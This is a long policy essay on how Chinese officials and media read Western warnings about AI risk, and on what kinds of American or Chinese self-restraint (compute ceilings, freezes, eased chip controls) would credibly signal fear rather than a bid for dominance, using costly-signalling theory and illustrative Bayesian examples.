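Duff found that 85 per cent of the sources were neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's argument. He calls the general pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", and some of his examples fit that description. The popular account AI Era, on the messaging app WeChat, called Amodei "gentle and elegant". A contributor to the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car that has already started to go over a cliff. But the 85 per cent figure doesn't measure sympathy, because a writer who summarises an essay without comment may agree with it, doubt it or just want readers.

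Duff estimates that Chinese articles on Amodei's essay reached more than a million people in total, as did those on *AI 2027*. State-affiliated outlets played a small part in the coverage. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered both, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The figure was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* but 18 per cent for *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei describes the Communist Party as a threat. One financial news service translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. A headhunting firm's translation referred to the party as "large state entities".

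Duff thinks editors and individual writers made these cuts themselves. The originals are freely accessible in mainland China, and some sources discussed China openly, which would be odd if the government had ordered silence. Self-censorship is one likely motive. Another is that readers of technology news may care more about new models than about geopolitics.

The cuts also make the neutral tone hard to interpret, because the financial service's translation did not name the Chinese government as an enemy. Some Chinese readers might have been much more suspicious of the original. Duff collected only articles about the four essays, so his sample leaves out editors who found an essay too foolish or sensitive to cover. Most of his sources were technology and finance outlets, whose writers have more interest in AI than in foreign policy.

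The study shows that many Chinese people first encounter these warnings as arguments about technology. They are not automatically suspicious, as the friendly reception of the 2023 pause letter also suggested. Duff inferred that China had no coherent, state-led account of transformative AI, but by September state newspapers were supplying one, at least for Amodei's proposals.

### How common is the suspicion?

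None of the three studies cited here measured how many Chinese officials, executives or leading scholars, the people whose opinions matter most, think Western safety arguments are a pretext. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, polled people in 47 countries and found that 69 per cent in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent in the United States. Wang (2026) cites this figure in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* but warns against taking it at face value. KPMG also asked the public about AI, not officials about American motives. Zeng's 2023 survey covered the general public as well, and Duff counted articles.

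Counting opinions in the Chinese press would not show how common the suspicion is, because censors affect which opinions appear. Wang, a human rights researcher, reports that censors have removed articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world. Complaints about job losses and scams can still circulate. An expert who thought Amodei was honest and China's newspapers were unfair would have to write close to the forbidden subjects to say so, and might well keep quiet. The suspicion therefore probably looks more widespread in state media than it is.

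Zhang found the same distrust in private conversations with well-informed people, who had nothing to gain by repeating a newspaper's line to him, so it would be wrong to conclude that censorship created it.

### Belief, bargaining or separate audiences

Chinese officials and state media may believe what they say in public, they may be taking a bargaining position before talks with Washington, or they may be telling different audiences different things.

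The main evidence that the accusation is sincere is where it appears. Chen made it in Chinese, in a magazine run by the internet regulator, and TC260's drafters put it in a technical document that Chinese companies are supposed to follow. Neither is an obvious place for an insincere claim aimed at Americans. They also had good grounds for suspicion, since U.S. officials said openly that they wanted as large a lead as possible. Chen and the drafters appear to believe that America wants to hold China back, but they do not claim that Americans only pretend to fear AI.

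Bargaining explains the timing better, since Xi was due to meet Trump in the United States later that month, with AI on the agenda. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes China Daily's remark that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". The remark amounts to a demand to be included in talks, which would be pointless if there were nothing to discuss.

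The Foreign Ministry's tone also fits this explanation, since a diplomat who wanted to keep both his grievance and his options might take the same tone. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering". The next day, when reporters asked him about the American experts' warnings, he called for governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

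If the grievance were only a bargaining position, it should soften when Washington gives ground. The United States relaxed its rules on the H200 chip in January 2026, but Chen and the framework still made the same complaint eight months later. This is only weak evidence that the grievance is sincere, because Washington kept most of its other controls. But Beijing had already made the complaint in its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, so it did not invent the grievance for this summit.

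The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best example of safety messaging aimed at foreigners. A coalition of Chinese universities, research institutes, AI laboratories and think tanks announced it at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, reverses the order. The association may be useful because foreign governments needed someone to talk to, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese officials worry about at home.

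Thorbecke suspects the same of framework 3.0, because TC260 published an English text that she thinks was clearly meant for Western readers. But the English follows a complete Chinese text, and state television explained the document to a Chinese audience two days after its release. The complaint about export controls and the warning about self-improving AI both appear in the Chinese version.

Logogram gives a broader reason to doubt that Chinese concern is a show. Most of the statements it collects come from Chinese speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. That would have been a poor way for the scientists to fool foreigners, and they mainly influenced other Chinese people. Logogram concedes that some experts may speak up mostly to join an international class of far-sighted thinkers, especially those who came to the subject late and have said little of substance.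 The argument applies better to scientists such as Huang than to ministers, who have to approve rules and spend money.

Colville, of the China Media Project, accepts that Chinese officials care about what they call AI safety, but says that much of it would count as unsafe in a freer society. Before launching a model, companies must register it with the internet regulator and meet the regulator's standards. The China Media Project examined sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, and found that they treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. It then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models praised the government's work and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government.

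Western officials who hear that China shares their concern for safety should remember those answers. But some of the concern about runaway AI seems real too, judging by who worked on the standards. Colville notes that two of these people had also co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, which he takes as a sign that the standards reflect how Chinese experts understand safety. It also suggests that some of the same experts work on both political control and catastrophic risk, and could be sincere about both.

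Separate audiences therefore explain differences in emphasis better than differences in belief. Chinese technology media stress the danger and often cut the politics, while state newspapers write mostly about the politics but concede the danger in a sentence or two. An American who reads only the Global Times in English will wrongly conclude that China dismisses the risk, roughly as a Chinese reader would misjudge American opinion by relying on President Trump's posts.

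## Why does restraining a rival prove so little about fear?

Officials in Beijing and Washington can only infer the other side's fears from its words and conduct. Political scientists have studied for half a century when such inferences are sound, and they have settled on the test that an act reveals a motive only if a government without that motive would probably have acted differently. By this test, chip controls on China reveal little about motive, because a government that feared AI and a government that wanted to dominate the world with it could both want them.

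### Acts that are hard to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices. A government can easily send a signal, whether or not it is true. An index is conduct that observers trust because faking it would take too great a sacrifice, or because it is too much a part of how the actor works. Jervis developed the distinction by combining Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's studies of how people present themselves to others, according to a profile of him, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. A minister's speech about the dangers of AI is a signal. If a laboratory kept its best model off the market for a year, that would be closer to an index, since few companies would give up a year's income just to appear concerned.

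A costly signal is an act that an actor would take if it had the motive it professes, but would find too costly if it did not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to create the cost. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive straight away. Or he can tie his hands with a public commitment, so that voters at home will punish him if he breaks it. In Fearon's model, leaders who use either method do not bluff.

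Fearon mainly studied how a government proves that it will fight, while Andrew Kydd studied how it can calm a rival. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A cooperative gesture is risky because the other side may take advantage of it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that such gestures can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run this risk for the sake of mutual cooperation. If the gesture is too small, an untrustworthy state will copy it to make its rival less wary, and if it is too large, even a trustworthy state won't dare to make it.

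Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2007) that even states that deeply mistrust each other can reassure each other, provided they really are trustworthy. But he also concludes that most Cold War mistrust was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. Suspicion between two governments is therefore not always a misunderstanding that better communication would clear up. Beijing might be right to suspect Washington, or Washington might be right to suspect Beijing.

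Experiments give the theory some support. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's game on people in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's methods changed how they judged a foreign leader's resolve. That survey was about threats, though, and people may treat reassurance differently. Kim's *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment, found that Americans take another state's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubt its friendlier ones. If Chinese officials have the same bias, which Kim did not test, they will read too much into a new chip control and too little into an American concession.

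Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They use four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before release.
- Sunk costs: a price that the sender pays at the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price that the sender has to go on paying later, such as continuing inspection of its AI systems or an accounting of the chips in its data centres.
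- Reducible costs: a price that the sender pays up front but can partly recover, such as an investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

In nearly all of these examples, a government or company accepts a burden on its own country's AI work, and none is a restriction on a rival. CSET also warns that a signal can fail because companies and foreign governments may disagree about what counts as a burden. Officials in Beijing may see little sacrifice in a step that a San Francisco company considers a serious one.

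### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. An observer in Beijing is trying to decide whether a rival state is acting out of fear of losing control of AI or to seek dominance. From past experience, he gives fear a 20 per cent probability and dominance 80 per cent.

The rival can impose controls on other countries, cap its own AI development, do both, or do neither. The observer estimates how likely each choice would be under each explanation. The likelihood ratio in the table is the probability of the choice if the rival is afraid, divided by its probability under the other explanation.

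| The rival's choice | Probability if afraid | Probability if seeking dominance | Likelihood ratio | Observer's belief in fear afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on others only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Controls and a cap on itself | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 38% |
| A cap on itself only | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 20% |

The last column is easiest to work out by imagining 1,000 such rivals, of which 200 are afraid and 800 seek dominance.

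1. Controls only: 80 of the 200 frightened states choose this (200 × 0.40), and so do 640 of the 800 dominance-seekers (800 × 0.80). Of the 720 states that choose controls only, 80 are afraid, which is 11 per cent.
2. Controls and a cap: 40 frightened states and 64 dominance-seekers choose both. 40 out of 104 is 38 per cent.
3. A cap only: 60 frightened states and 16 dominance-seekers choose this. 60 out of 76 is 79 per cent.
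4. Neither: 20 frightened states and 80 dominance-seekers do nothing. 20 out of 100 is 20 per cent, so the observer has learned nothing.

Seeing controls without a cap lowers the observer's belief that the state is afraid from 20 to 11 per cent. He expects a frightened state to cap its own AI half of the time, with or without controls (0.20 + 0.30), and a dominance-seeker to do so only one time in ten, so the absence of a cap is evidence against fear.

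If he instead decides that a frightened state would choose controls alone with a probability of 0.80, then 160 of the 200 frightened states do so, along with the same 640 dominance-seekers. Frightened states make up 160 of those 800, or 20 per cent, so his belief stays where it started. Controls are consistent with fear, and they count against it only if he expects a frightened state to restrain itself as well.

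Controls can't be strong evidence of fear either, whatever we assume about frightened states, because dominance-seekers impose them so readily. Even if every frightened state chose controls alone, only 200 of the 840 states doing so would be frightened, and the observer's belief that such a state was frightened would rise only to 24 per cent.

The argument that frightened states rarely cap themselves leaves the other three choices with a combined probability of 0.20 instead of 0.60. If they keep their old proportions, a cap alone raises the observer's belief to 56 per cent, not 79. The argument therefore excuses a government that has not restrained itself, but it also makes self-restraint less convincing as evidence of fear when it happens.

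The conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate. An American who starts at 80 per cent, because he knows and trusts the people involved, would lower his estimate to 67 per cent after seeing controls alone. He and the observer in Beijing would agree about every probability in the table but still disagree about what the government wants, and each would probably think the other was ignoring the evidence.

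The observer can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. If he halved the odds for each of three rounds of American chip rules, his belief would fall to about 3 per cent. But Washington's October 2023 rules closed loopholes in the 2022 rules, so he should have learned little new from the second round if he already knew about the first. Likewise, a Chinese newspaper's list of a dozen American restrictions is weaker evidence of a motive than a dozen independent pieces of evidence would be.

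The US government said that it feared China's armed forces, a third motive besides fear of losing control of AI and a wish for dominance. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains how this motive can lead to sweeping controls. A security dilemma arises when one state's attempt to protect itself makes another state less safe. AI chips make the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot easily tell their civilian uses from their military ones. Kot argues that this difficulty, which the Commerce Department also cited, led Washington to move from refusing particular buyers to restricting the whole country. Kot's argument rests on a single case, but it shows how a government could adopt controls that look like economic containment without having aimed for it.

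Adding this third motive to the example doesn't help the case for fear of AI. If the observer assigned half of his 80 per cent to fear of China's army, and states with that fear behaved exactly like dominance-seekers, his belief in fear of AI would still fall to 11 per cent after controls alone. The remaining 89 per cent would split evenly between the other two explanations, and he could not tell from the controls which was right.

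### Lost sales as a sign of sincerity

Export controls cost the country that imposes them money, so they might seem to be a costly signal that its government is really worried. American chipmakers lose Chinese customers, perhaps for good. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes how Chinese cities pay companies to use domestic chips. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese AI chips and 30 per cent if it uses others, while Hangzhou refunds 30 and 20 per cent. Engineers then adapt their models and software to the domestic hardware, which makes it expensive to switch back. Sun argues that American controls strengthen this system by making foreign chips scarcer and the subsidised ones more attractive.

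It must want something badly, but that need not be safety. A costly signal works only if the act is harder to bear for the impostor than for the sincere actor, and here it is probably the other way round. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a dominance-seeker values holding back its rival at 10 and a frightened state values it at 6. Each imposes controls if their value exceeds the lost sales:

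- If the lost sales cost 3, both states impose controls.
- If they cost 8, only the dominance-seeker does.
- If they cost 12, neither does.

There is no level of export losses at which only the frightened state would impose controls. Higher losses would therefore make controls *worse* evidence of fear, since only the state that most wanted to beat its rival would still be willing to bear them.

Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar result in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty. They argue that making a large sacrifice up front does not work well, because an aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from being believed. It would make the same sacrifice, wait until it had the advantage, and then exploit it.

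The values of 6 and 10 could be wrong. A state that thought a Chinese AI accident might kill millions of Americans could value controls more than any dominance-seeker would, and accept losses that a dominance-seeker would not. The controls would then be evidence of fear. But this state should be just as worried about an accident in California, where the most advanced systems are. If it spends heavily to prevent an accident in China and nothing to prevent one in California, it must fear something particular to China.

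A cap on the state's own AI helps the frightened state and hurts the dominance-seeker. Suppose each loses 5 in power and income under the cap. The frightened state gains 7 in safety, so it comes out ahead by 2. The dominance-seeker doubts the danger and gains only 1, so it ends up behind by 4. Only the frightened state has reason to accept the cap, which is why the cap changed the observer's belief so much more than the controls did.

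The export losses are evidence against the accusation that the US government's motive is purely commercial, because a government interested only in its companies' earnings would not forbid its chipmakers to sell to one of their largest markets. That evidence became weaker when Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip for a 25 per cent fee. Sun describes this as using export controls to set a price instead of to protect security. Trump would not have allowed the sales for a fee if he had thought the danger of selling that chip was unlimited.

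The losses are even weaker evidence about Anthropic, which does not sell chips. Nvidia and AMD would bear the direct cost of the ban that Amodei requests. Anthropic buys computing power, and the US government assumes that American and Chinese buyers compete for the same supply, since its conditions for H200 sales protect American customers from longer waits. A ban might therefore save Anthropic money.

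### The case for a lead

A more serious reply is that a frightened state *should* want controls first. That would justify raising the figure for controls alone from 0.40 to 0.80.

Making advanced AI safe takes time, because developers have to test each system, find out why it misbehaves and correct it before they build the next one. If two countries are level and only one stops to do this work, the other takes the lead. The careful country then has no influence over the most dangerous systems, and the world is no safer than before. But a country that is a year ahead can spend some months on safety and still be in front.

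Chip controls also reduce the danger directly, since a rival with fewer chips builds fewer powerful systems, and they don't require the rival's consent. A treaty to slow down together might be better, but it would take years to negotiate and would depend on inspections that neither side yet knows how to carry out. Someone who was terrified of AI, had no agreement with China and did not trust Chinese laboratories could reasonably start by restricting chips.

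On this view, a lead lets the country ahead slow down for safety without being overtaken. The argument is coherent, and Chinese critics who treat supporting both chip controls and a slowdown as an obvious contradiction have not answered it.

### How much slowing could the lead buy?

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but most estimates of the US lead are much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is a proxy for China's lag because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but it is a rough one because Chinese companies do not release all their models openly. In November Amodei wrote that US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

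ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a third estimate, putting China six to seven months behind. It estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if China could not follow the Americans so closely. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They distil American models, buy similar training data more cheaply once someone else has shown that it works, and adopt techniques that American companies have already proved. If the American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would lose some of this advantage.

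The table shows each estimate minus a slowdown of one or two years, assuming China does not slow down for its own reasons. The last row uses ChinaTalk's larger figure as the effective lead if China lost all the benefit of following.

| Estimate of the lead | After a one-year slowdown | After a two-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's proxy: 4 months | China 8 months ahead | China 20 months ahead |
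| ChinaTalk: 6–7 months | China 5–6 months ahead | China 17–18 months ahead |
| Amodei's usual maximum: 6–12 months | Level, or China up to 6 months ahead | China 12–18 months ahead |
| ChinaTalk, without following: 13–14 months | US 1–2 months ahead | China 10–11 months ahead |

By every estimate, the lead is too short for two years of extra care, and only the most generous estimate leaves any lead after one year. The existing lead could allow a few months of extra care, but not as much as Amodei says he needs, so the rest would have to come from a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown.

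He wants to lengthen America's lead and expects tighter controls to do so over three to five years, but the swarm of agents he fears could arrive within six to twelve months. If that forecast is right, caution will be needed long before the controls have delivered most of their benefit. A longer lead might still help with the more powerful systems that come later, but the first slowdown would have to rely on the lead America already has.

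The ChinaTalk article suggests a solution, though it supports slowing down more than it supports new controls. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing the lead, even without an agreement with China. If American companies held back finished models for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might not change much. But this delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American laboratories. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would slow it, and according to the article, they would likely reduce the lead substantially but not eliminate it.

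One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If the multiple were ten, a company that gave up half of its chips would fall back by only about 0.3 of a step, since ten to the power of 0.3 is roughly two. This makes a slowdown look like a smaller sacrifice. But halving China's supply of chips would also set it back by only about 0.3 of a step, so the controls would delay China less than one might expect from the number of chips withheld.

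If slowing down requires so little sacrifice, it is also weaker evidence of fear. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, similarly argues that Amodei's proposal need not weaken Western dominance of AI, because China is too far behind. This may reassure Americans, but an observer in Beijing will notice that someone seeking dominance could accept such a slowdown too, so the version easiest for Washington to accept would do the least to persuade China.

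A lead over China also does nothing about the race between American companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, which he called "very substantial". Google had released four new Gemini models in the weeks before he announced the delay. Anthropic was giving up part of its position against Google and OpenAI, and chip controls on China could not protect it from them. For the country to slow down, the government would have to make every leading company do so, but Trump, whose view according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) is that "whoever wins AI wins", wants to keep the lead.

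Beijing may see little difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Readers who think this way will hear a request from Anthropic for a longer American lead as a request from Washington, and will judge it by what Washington does with the lead.

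Finally, the argument assumes that China behaves the same way however far behind it is. Patell and Guest point out that a government that feared an overwhelming American advantage might build and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up or, in the extreme case, attack before America obtained that advantage. A longer lead would then make Chinese laboratories less careful, even as it gave American ones more time to be careful. Bauschard asks how China would react to the advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. Both questions are hard for someone who mainly fears loss of control, since the lead is useful only if the leader's own systems remain obedient.

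### What a sincere believer would promise

Someone who wants a lead only to make time for caution should be willing to say how they will use that time. Someone who wants dominance would avoid saying so, because they would lose a month of advantage for every month they used for caution.

The lead itself needs to be specified first. Bauschard asks which capabilities it would cover, how large it would be, and how long it would last. A believer could answer with a measure, a number of months, and a person or institution to do the measuring.

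The second is how much of the lead is spent on safety. In 2025 Amodei spoke of spending six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it, though he did not offer that as a rule. At the same ratio, a four-month lead would allow one month of safety work, and a slowdown of one to two years would need a lead of four to eight years.

Amodei's November proposals come closer to a schedule. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six waits of 14 days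 total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days, which is at least in the range of the year or two that Amodei wants. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Still, the proposed law would use up a significant part of the lead, while Anthropic's own rule uses up only a small part.

A believer could also offer to relax the chip controls once the lead reached the required length, which Amodei has not done. Such an offer would help reveal his motive, because a believer would lose little by making it and someone seeking dominance would lose a great deal.

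A president who feared AI would also start slowing down early. Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt a promise to hold back later. As a country becomes more powerful, the penalty for breaking its word shrinks relative to what it could gain. Its leaders and their aims may also change. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to. A promise to slow down after the lead has become overwhelming is therefore least credible when it has to be kept. Slowing down for one month now, out of a lead of four or six, would give China better evidence of fear than promising to slow down for a year out of a lead that does not exist yet.

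Chinese companies and officials who use the argument in reverse, as Huawei's Eric Xu did, should answer the same questions. If catching up is supposed to make caution possible, they should be able to say how close China has to get, who will decide when it is close enough, and what its laboratories will then stop doing.

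## What would self-restraint have to look like to be believed?

A government that limits its own AI work gives better evidence that it fears AI than one that limits a rival's. But a government seeking dominance could fake this evidence with a limit that sacrificed little or was easy to evade. One way to test what makes a limit convincing is to remove its features one at a time and ask what a government seeking dominance could still do. The answers apply equally to Beijing and Washington.

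### Seven conditions

1. *The measure binds only the state's own actors.* Otherwise the state could write a rule that looks general but falls mostly on others. A worldwide licence for training large models would do this if the state's own laboratories already met the terms.

2. *It covers military and intelligence projects.* Otherwise the government could stop its commercial laboratories and carry on the same work at a military site, perhaps with the same engineers. It would keep the systems that a dominance-seeker wants most.

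3. *It gives up a capability that the state values.* Otherwise the state could renounce something it had no plans to build. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare proposed ceilings on training compute, the amount of arithmetic a developer may use to train one model. The ceilings run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range, so a ceiling may cost a laboratory a great deal or nothing. Even a low ceiling loosens over time, because researchers learn to train equally good models with less computing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. After two years, a developer under a fixed ceiling could build what once took 9 to 3,600 times as much. Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well.

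4. *It neither depends on new limits on the rival nor comes with them.* A state that slows down for three months and tightens chip controls for three years has gained from the exchange, if winning is what it wants. If the state will only act once its rival accepts limits, it can make the offer expecting a refusal and give up nothing.

5. *The rival can check it.* Otherwise the government could announce a halt and continue in secret. Testing the other country's public products would not expose this, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, because a state can use its best models privately, for cyberattacks or for research on the next model.

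6. *It is hard to undo quietly.* Otherwise the state could wait until its rival relaxed and then resume. The measure need not be permanent, since a frightened government might reasonably go on once its researchers had solved the problem, but the rival has to be able to see that happen. Deleting a finished model fails this condition. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so nobody could prove that no copy remained. It would be more convincing never to train the model.

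7. *It does not enrich the leading domestic firms.* Otherwise the firms' lobbying would explain the measure without any fear of AI, and a dominance-seeker would be glad to see its national champions grow richer. A licensing scheme that only three companies could afford would be an example.

Few real measures will meet all seven conditions, and exempting the armed forces hurts credibility more than letting a chip company earn some extra money. The conditions also concern only what an act reveals about motive, and a sensible policy may reveal very little. A state that met them all could weaken its own AI industry while its rival carried on and took advantage.

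### Five designs compared

The table applies the conditions to five measures that a leading AI power might adopt. A "ceiling" is a domestic limit on training compute.

| Condition | Delayed release, training continues | Ceiling that exempts defence | Ceiling without exemption | Mutual freeze at present levels | Full ceiling, some chip controls relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds only its own actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
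| Covers military and intelligence work | No | No | Yes | Only if the terms say so | Yes |
| Gives up valued capability | Very little | Partly | Yes, if low enough | Little for the leader | Yes, and part of the lead |
| No new limits on the rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rival can check it | Public release only | No | Partly | Partly | Partly; chip sales are easier |
| Hard to undo quietly | No | No | While monitoring lasts | While monitoring lasts | As for a full ceiling, and the seller can't take chips back |
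| Does not enrich leading firms | Mostly | Doubtful | Mostly | No | No, chipmakers gain |

A company loses sales when it delays a release, which is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. The delay is weak evidence about the state's motives, because training continues and the country's intelligence agencies may already be using the withheld model. A state seeking dominance might even prefer to keep its best models private so that its rival's laboratories could not learn from them.

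Generals would probably accept the ceiling that exempts defence more readily than a full one, and companies that had to cancel products would see it as a serious sacrifice. But the government could pay the same companies to train the larger models under defence contracts. The exemption also makes little sense as a response to loss of control, since a system that escapes from a military laboratory is at least as dangerous as one that escapes from a commercial one. A rival might well become more suspicious after such a law, because only the military would then have the most capable systems.

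Removing the exemption forces a country seeking dominance to give up what it wants. This is by far the most convincing of the three purely domestic designs, if the ceiling is low enough to stop work the laboratories had planned. Its weakness is that foreigners would have to check military sites.

Relaxing some chip controls as well is a second sacrifice, because it helps the rival catch up while the leader stands still. A government that wanted only to win would rarely do both. But chipmakers would profit from the sales, and the treasury might too, so an observer could explain the sales by money alone. When Trump allowed the H200 sales for a fee, critics accused him of selling out national security (Babic and Wong 2026). A government that wanted such sales to reassure its rival should charge no fee and publicly tie them to the ceiling.

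### Why a mutual freeze favours the leader

A freeze at present levels would stop both countries but preserve the American lead in training compute. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese one uses 4. If each country froze at its own level, that gap would remain for as long as the agreement lasted. A common ceiling of 10 would let China catch up, while a ceiling of 4 would require only the United States to cut back, though it would still have the models it had already trained.

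A freeze on chip ownership would raise the same problem, because it would lock in a very unequal distribution. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI that attributed to China 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 5.5 per cent. China's real access is greater, since its companies have also rented chips abroad. A model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so the country with more chips can run many more copies. If those copies work on AI research, the leader could keep pulling ahead during the freeze unless the agreement restricted research too.

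If the country leading in AI sought dominance, it would have good reason to propose a freeze, because a freeze would keep it from being overtaken. The same proposal from the country in second place would be stronger evidence that it feared AI, since it would be giving up its chance to win. But that proposal could also be selfish. If Beijing expected chip controls to widen the gap, it might want a freeze while the gap was still small.

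Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chinese leaders who believe they can catch up could refuse a freeze even if they were as frightened of AI as Amodei is.

Chinese leaders might also accept a truce without believing that American fears are sincere. An article on the security site Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is, because if both powers reach transformative AI at about the same time, neither can dominate the other. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says that without a truce, coming second could mean annihilation in a later war. A secure second place is attractive by comparison. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says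 that slowing AI down requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

A freeze may be worth signing even though it reveals little about the leading country's motives. That country would reveal more by accepting a common ceiling and letting the other country rise to it.

### Should existing controls be lifted?

The fourth condition rules out new limits on the rival. It leaves open whether a state must also lift existing limits, and there is a good case on each side.

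The case for lifting the chip controls is that they would keep holding China back after the United States began to restrain itself. If the United States stopped at 10 while the controls held China at 4, it would get most of the benefits of a mutual freeze without negotiating one. According to *MAD problem*, a reposted press article citing people familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the controls were lifted.

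Some people who fear superintelligence also support easing the controls. The forum writer alesziegler argues in *alesziegler's quick takes* that if superintelligence is close, the world needs an immediate international pause, and that competition between the United States and China is probably the main obstacle. On this view, easing the controls is worth the loss of advantage if it makes a pause possible.

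The first reasons for keeping the export controls on AI chips are the ones Washington gave in 2022, which concerned China's armed forces. A government can fear both the Chinese military and runaway AI, and it would have to ignore the first fear to prove the second by lifting the controls. Fear of runaway AI is also a reason to keep them, because chips are hard to get back once they have spread, and Barnett thinks wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development, and three of them include export controls on AI chips. If many governments that fear runaway AI would still keep the controls, then keeping them is weak evidence that a government does not fear it.

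Controls are also useful in bargaining, because a negotiator who gives them up beforehand has less to offer later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues for keeping up the pressure during talks, partly because Beijing is unlikely to accept limits on its AI development.

Leaving the controls as they are is probably enough to meet the condition. An observer in Beijing has already taken the existing controls into account, so a domestic ceiling would still be new evidence. Relaxing the controls would be stronger evidence, but fear alone would not lead a government to do that.

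"Not extended" needs a definition because an unchanged rule can become stricter. If American companies buy better chips every year while the limit for Chinese buyers stays at the level of the H200, China falls further behind without any new rule. A real standstill would keep the gap between the chips each side can buy constant, so the limit would have to rise. Washington would also call closing a loophole enforcement, while Beijing would call it a new restriction, and the affected company would lose access either way. If Washington had announced a ceiling in November 2026, in the same weeks as its move against Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, few people in Beijing would have considered the condition met.

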